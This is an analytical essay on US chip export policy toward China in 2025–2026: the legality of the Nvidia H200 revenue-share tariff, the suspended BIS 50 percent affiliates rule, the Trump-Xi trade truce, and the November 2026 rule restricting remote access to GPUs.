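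The January 2026 arrangement changed both arguments. The administration could now deny that it was charging a licence fee, because it collected the money as an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. But the arrangement also brought the chips into the United States before sending them to China, which largely removes the defence Harrell had outlined. Dong (2026) makes this point in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* and concludes that the charge is in substance an export tax.

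Section 232 is also an uncertain legal basis for the chip tariff. It allows a president to "adjust the imports" of goods when the Commerce Department finds that those imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power covers licence fees, and in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under a different law, it observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. But the chip proclamation exempts imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies. The tariff therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, which enter the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) suggests that a court might therefore see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

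The same analysis treats the other questions as open. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, and the ban's phrase "in connection with" may be broad enough to cover a charge under another statute. Under the Export Clause, the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes, but it has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, and fees that match the cost of a government service. A percentage of the chips' value is unlikely to qualify as such a fee, although the State Department's $4,000 registration fee might. The administration's best reply is that the tariff could apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to chips that Nvidia made in America and sold to China.

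Dong's case against the arrangement is more persuasive on the substance than on who could sue. She lists many possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud providers, AI companies and states that tax Nvidia. For most of them, the injury comes from the licences, so they would have to show that the government issued the licences because of the payment. Trump's remarks to Huang help them show this, but Harrell's reading makes it harder, because if Trump had already decided that the H20 was safe, he might have approved the sales without the payment.

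Harrell doubted that anyone had standing to sue except a company in a similar position that applied for a licence and was told to pay. Nvidia had little reason to object, since keeping 85 percent of the revenue was better than getting none. The Congressional Research Service adds that a chipmaker that won in court could then lose its licence.

### Sales, lawsuits and investigations in 2026

Harrell predicted in August 2025 that other exporters would eventually sue if such fees became routine. The administration has since written a fee into formal policy, but no exporter is known to have challenged it. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the payments were unlawful. They asked only for access to the company's records.

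For months, the sales brought in little money. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August Nvidia reported its first sales, which were small, and wrote down $400 million of unsold H200s (BigGo Finance, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*, 2026). Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would bring the government about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full sale price.

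On November 17 the company announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why or whether the halt was permanent. Reuters had reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. House files released two days later showed that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 for sale to Chinese companies.

The administration was tightening other controls by then, despite the prospect of revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported that Commerce had begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

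Congress has become the more likely place for a challenge. In November, senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Their party takes control of Congress in January 2027. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Trump and Nvidia of violating the constitutional limits on export fees, according to Shilov's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (2026). A pending House bill would generally require Congress to approve each licence for certain chips.

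Harrell had said he would watch whether the revenue share spread to other exports or remained a one-off. It has since spread to a better chip, at a higher rate. Huang told the House committees in December 2026 that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips, which it still cannot sell to China.

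## September 2025 to December 2026: the 50 percent rule and the trade truce

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its affiliates rule, also called the 50 percent rule, into effect on September 29, 2025. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Four days before the suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, BIS filed a two-month extension. The rule will return after January 10, 2027, unless officials postpone it again. The affiliates rule was a more serious measure than the chip design software letters of May 2025, which had looked like bargaining chips almost from the start. Officials had debated the rule since before the London talks, and it closed a real gap in the Entity List.

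### The gap and the rule

The Entity List names companies individually. A subsidiary that BIS had not listed could generally buy American goods without the licence its parent needed, so a listed company could move its purchasing to an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties faced the same restrictions as its owners. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, ownership could be direct or indirect, and BIS added together the stakes of different listed owners. Kharon, a research company, explained that the rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by some of the parties under Treasury sanctions.

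Suppose two listed companies hold 30 percent and 25 percent of a Chinese circuit board maker that is not itself listed. Before September 29, an American supplier could sell the circuit board maker any part that ordinary Chinese customers could buy without a licence. Under the rule, the two stakes add up to 55 percent, so the supplier needs a licence, just as it would to sell to the owners. If the second owner cuts its stake to 19 percent, the total falls to 49 percent and the rule no longer covers the circuit board maker.

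The supplier has to work this out for itself, and it may know its customer well without knowing who owns the customer's shareholders. *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths, National Security Controls* reports that some technology executives and lobbyists called the research onerous or impossible. It also cites an estimate by the data company WireScreen that the rule expanded the Entity List from roughly 1,300 China-related parties to more than 20,000. That figure counts companies, many of which may never have bought anything that American rules control.

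Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush, pointed out that the State Department's arms controls and the Treasury's financial sanctions already used the same standard. He thought it made little sense to sanction a company but not its majority-owned subsidiaries. Commerce had similarly described the change to other departments as closing a loophole, and officials at the Treasury and elsewhere were surprised by how much it covered.

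Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how far the effects could spread. Its majority owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company under US sanctions. In September Dutch officials tried to assert control over Nexperia, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factories in China, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. In *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal*, the law firm Wiley thought the Dutch move was probably related to the affiliates rule.

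### China's response and the truce

BIS issued the rule shortly after a phone call between Trump and Xi, and Chinese officials said it violated a consensus reached in earlier meetings. American officials denied promising to hold back export controls, though some privately complained about Commerce's timing. On October 9, China's commerce ministry announced new restrictions on rare earths and on the equipment and technology for processing them. The restrictions applied worldwide and covered products made with the minerals. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing compared their structure to American export controls, which also apply far beyond US borders.

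US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the Chinese complaints a pretext. Ten days is a short time to draft rules of that scope, so China may well have had them ready, but the affiliates rule gave Beijing an occasion to use them. American industry had already learned in the spring what a magnet shortage would do. *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths, National Security Controls* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the restrictions to a bazooka aimed at the free world's industry.

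Trump and Xi reached their truce in South Korea on October 30. The United States reduced some tariffs and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), agreed to suspend the affiliates rule and new port fees on Chinese ships for one year from November 10. China agreed to suspend its October rare earth rules for the same period, buy American soybeans, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, end its investigations of American chip companies, and let Nexperia's Chinese factories export again.

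Officials had contradicted each other over whether the H20 licences were part of a bargain with Beijing. This time Bessent described the exchange openly, telling Fox Business that Washington would suspend the affiliates rule "for a year in return for the suspension" of China's rare earth licensing, as Kharon reported.

Each government had therefore paused a measure that was only weeks old, and China kept the rare earth licences it had introduced in April. The American measure is likely to lose force faster than the Chinese one during a long pause, because listed Chinese companies can use those months to rearrange who owns what. Former US officials warned in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that the delay could make the rule ineffective. The owners of the circuit board maker would need to sell only a little over 5 percent of its shares to someone who is not on a list to escape the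 rule. But some parent companies will refuse to give up a majority, so the rule would still catch many subsidiaries if it returned.

### The extension of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, a summit covered in CSIS's *What did the Trump-Xi Summit Achieve?* (2026), and again in Washington in September. The affiliates rule stayed suspended throughout. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months and to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods on each side. They also announced an agricultural working group, a deal on American coal and plans for communication about AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). None of these items eased any other export control.

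BIS filed its extension on November 5, and China extended its side of the truce on November 9. China's extension included its waivers for critical minerals and related technologies, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Both sets of suspensions now end on January 10.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no security reason for leaving the rule suspended. In its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and did not mention China or the trade talks. After a year, the agency had neither defended nor revised the rule. It said that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule and would do so in later rulemakings.

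### Harrell on détente

Harrell is not known to have commented publicly on the suspension. He came closest in a Statecraft interview on January 14, 2026, when he described Trump's turn toward détente and a managed trading relationship with China. He said Trump had backed off on tariffs so far that the small remaining gap between China and countries such as Vietnam might no longer put China at much of a disadvantage. He also cited the new rule allowing H200 sales, but didn't mention the affiliates rule, which would have been another good example.

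Harrell said that about 80 percent of Venezuela's oil and 90 percent of Iran's was going to China, and that China had built up a "ghost fleet" of tankers beyond American jurisdiction, so sanctions on ships no longer stopped the trade. He thought the United States still had "a lot of economic leverage" that Trump could have used to press China to buy less Venezuelan oil. But getting tough over Venezuela and Iran "would probably blow up his trade deal", so Trump had the military seize Venezuelan tankers instead.

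Harrell offered no inside evidence for this reading of the president's motives. If he is right, the truce constrained American policy well beyond technology, because Washington preferred to use force against the ships rather than put economic pressure on the main buyer.

Daleep Singh, another former Biden official, made the interview's harshest comments on the chip trade. He said "we're trading chips for rare earths" and compared the new export control policy to "a tolled drawbridge". He thought China had given "not very much in return" for the H200 licences, although he agreed with the interviewer that the resumption of rare earth supplies was important. Harrell, whose lessons from the year were more about method, wanted future presidents to combine tariffs, investment and other economic tools, and Congress to oversee their use more closely.

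He also observed that most of America's large trading partners had given in to Trump's tariff demands, while China had "retaliated hard". He did not link this to export controls, but the link is clear, since Washington suspended a security rule for the country that retaliated hardest.

In testimony to the House Select Committee on China on September 16, 2026, Harrell argued that the United States should restrict risky Chinese products before they become established. In Europe and other open markets, he said, Chinese internet-connected vehicles had grown from low single digits to 20 to 25 percent of new sales within 18 to 24 months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, he warned that the same could happen in America without "strong and durable action". He was talking about imports, not the suspended export rule.

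Another part of the testimony is more relevant because it deals with a similar weakness in import rules. A Chinese company can legally ship components to a third country for final assembly, and American law will then usually treat the product as coming from that country. Harrell suggested that for high-risk products the rules should also consider where the components come from. Unless the law is clearer, he said, companies will keep doing what seems economically rational to them. A listed company that buys through an unlisted subsidiary exploits a similar gap, so his reasoning seems to favour something like the affiliates rule, though he has not said so.

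### The argument about precedent

Padilla made the main argument against the suspension on the day of the truce. "Export controls have now become a tradable item in the relationship," he said, and he accused the administration of discarding decades of precedent. The software deal had already raised worries that Beijing would ask for more and that officials would hesitate to write new controls. Those worries now applied to a rule that closed a real security gap.

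By January 2026 the administration was refraining from export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The truce did not require this restraint. What the United States gave up for the deal is therefore hard to measure, because officials do not publish a list of the measures they decided not to take.

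Henrietta Levin went further in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Opinion Global reprinted as *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China*. She argued that Washington had given Beijing "an effective veto" over how the United States protects itself from certain threats. In a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, four Democratic senators, including party leader Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump to restore the rule.

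There is less evidence that China won further concessions. Trump approved H200 exports to China less than two months after the truce, but Nvidia's lobbying and the revenue share could also explain that decision. If Beijing asked for more relief at the 2026 summits, it does not appear to have won anything as clear as the suspension of the affiliates rule.

### Did Washington have a choice?

Some analysts thought the administration had little choice, because China's restrictions had already forced some manufacturers to halt production lines and supplies were running short again in the autumn. Harrell's testimony supports part of this argument, because a country that needs years to replace its rare earth supplies cannot simply refuse to bargain when China cuts them off. But this does not show that Washington had to make a concession on export controls. China also received tariff cuts and relief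 from port fees, and although no one outside the talks can know whether it would have settled for those, it probably would not have, given how strongly it had objected to the affiliates rule.

Many American companies wanted the deal. Sean Stein, president of the U.S.-China Business Council, called the suspension of the affiliates rule and of China's October controls "especially welcome news." The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted in May that both governments could reverse everything they had agreed to, and that the deadlines in late 2026 gave them an incentive to keep relations stable. It also found that China had generally kept the promises that were easy to check. The truce has worked so far in that both sides renewed it when it expired.

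BIS extended the suspension without changing the rule's text, which suggests that the trade talks mattered more than the rule's defects. Critics of the rule could argue that the United States gave up very little, because the rule was too broad to enforce sensibly. Going from 1,300 parties to more than 20,000 overnight was a lot to ask of exporters. But this was a reason to improve the rule, and BIS had a year and a file of public comments to help it do so. It could have limited the rule to subsidiaries of the most dangerous companies, or published the names of the affiliates it knew about.

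### Could some controls be off limits?

A possible compromise is for Washington to declare in advance which controls it will never negotiate and leave the others open to bargaining. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025), a CNAS article from two weeks before the truce, described controls as changing from a narrow security tool into a broader tool of trade policy. CNAS's condition for easing controls is that security must not suffer, and a public list would turn that condition into a commitment. Allies would know which American restrictions they could rely on before adopting their own, and officials could strengthen those restrictions without worrying that a negotiator would soon trade them away.

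But China would treat everything left off the list as negotiable and concentrate its pressure there. A list also helps only if people believe it. Officials kept Nvidia's advanced chips out of the London talks in June 2025, but by December Trump had approved H200 sales to China. A president could abandon his own list just as easily, so Congress would probably have to write it into law. Singh, on Statecraft, proposed a related doctrine with "limiting principles" for sanctions, tariffs and export controls, but he focused on how often governments use these tools and did not say which ones they should refuse to trade.

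The affiliates rule would be hard to place on such a list because it does not control any particular technology. It determines whether a company on the Entity List can get around its listing, so without the rule, a promise never to remove a dangerous company from the Entity List would be worth much less.

### The controls of late 2026

On November 16, 2026, a week after the truce extension, BIS filed a major rule aimed at China, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies can use AI chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places, or with an ultimate parent there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also created the licence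 requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and makes it harder for factories to produce chips for designers that Washington has not approved.

BIS now has a rule that lets it cut off the kind of rented access that Janet Egan had suggested as a safer alternative to chip sales. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, treats the rule as part of America's technological competition with China. The rule also relies on corporate ownership, because it covers customers anywhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS was willing to consider who owns a subsidiary that rents computing power, even while it kept the general ownership rule suspended.

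Levin's claim now looks too strong, because an administration that had given Beijing a full veto would not have issued this rule. China also did not immediately abandon the truce. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that on November 24 China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. But the extension lasts only until January 27, 2027, and China may still respond in another way.

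Padilla's narrower claim is better supported. For most of a year after the truce, the administration appears to have avoided new controls that might anger China. It acted after domestic pressure had grown. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule came amid worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The trade talks seem to have made new controls politically harder to impose without ruling them out.

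Harrell's description of a managed trading relationship has also proved fairly accurate, since the two presidents kept meeting and renewed the truce. He acknowledged that the détente might be temporary, and the November rule shows that it never covered all of technology policy.

Washington may be increasingly tempted to trade away export controls because American courts have struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, which were another source of leverage. The administration plans to replace the tariffs under a different law, and Beijing has said it may adjust its own in response, according to AsiaOne. Until the replacements are in place, export controls make up a larger share of what the United States can offer or threaten.

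Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, says Washington could either treat technology controls as part of its deals with China or robustly enforce the controls on chips and computing power. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, who wrote it, think a middle path is more likely. BIS already seemed to be taking one in November, when it extended the suspension of one rule and issued another within two weeks. On this path, exporters have to plan around the negotiating calendar. An American supplier may be able to sell parts to the circuit board maker without a licence in December but need one for the same shipment on January 11.
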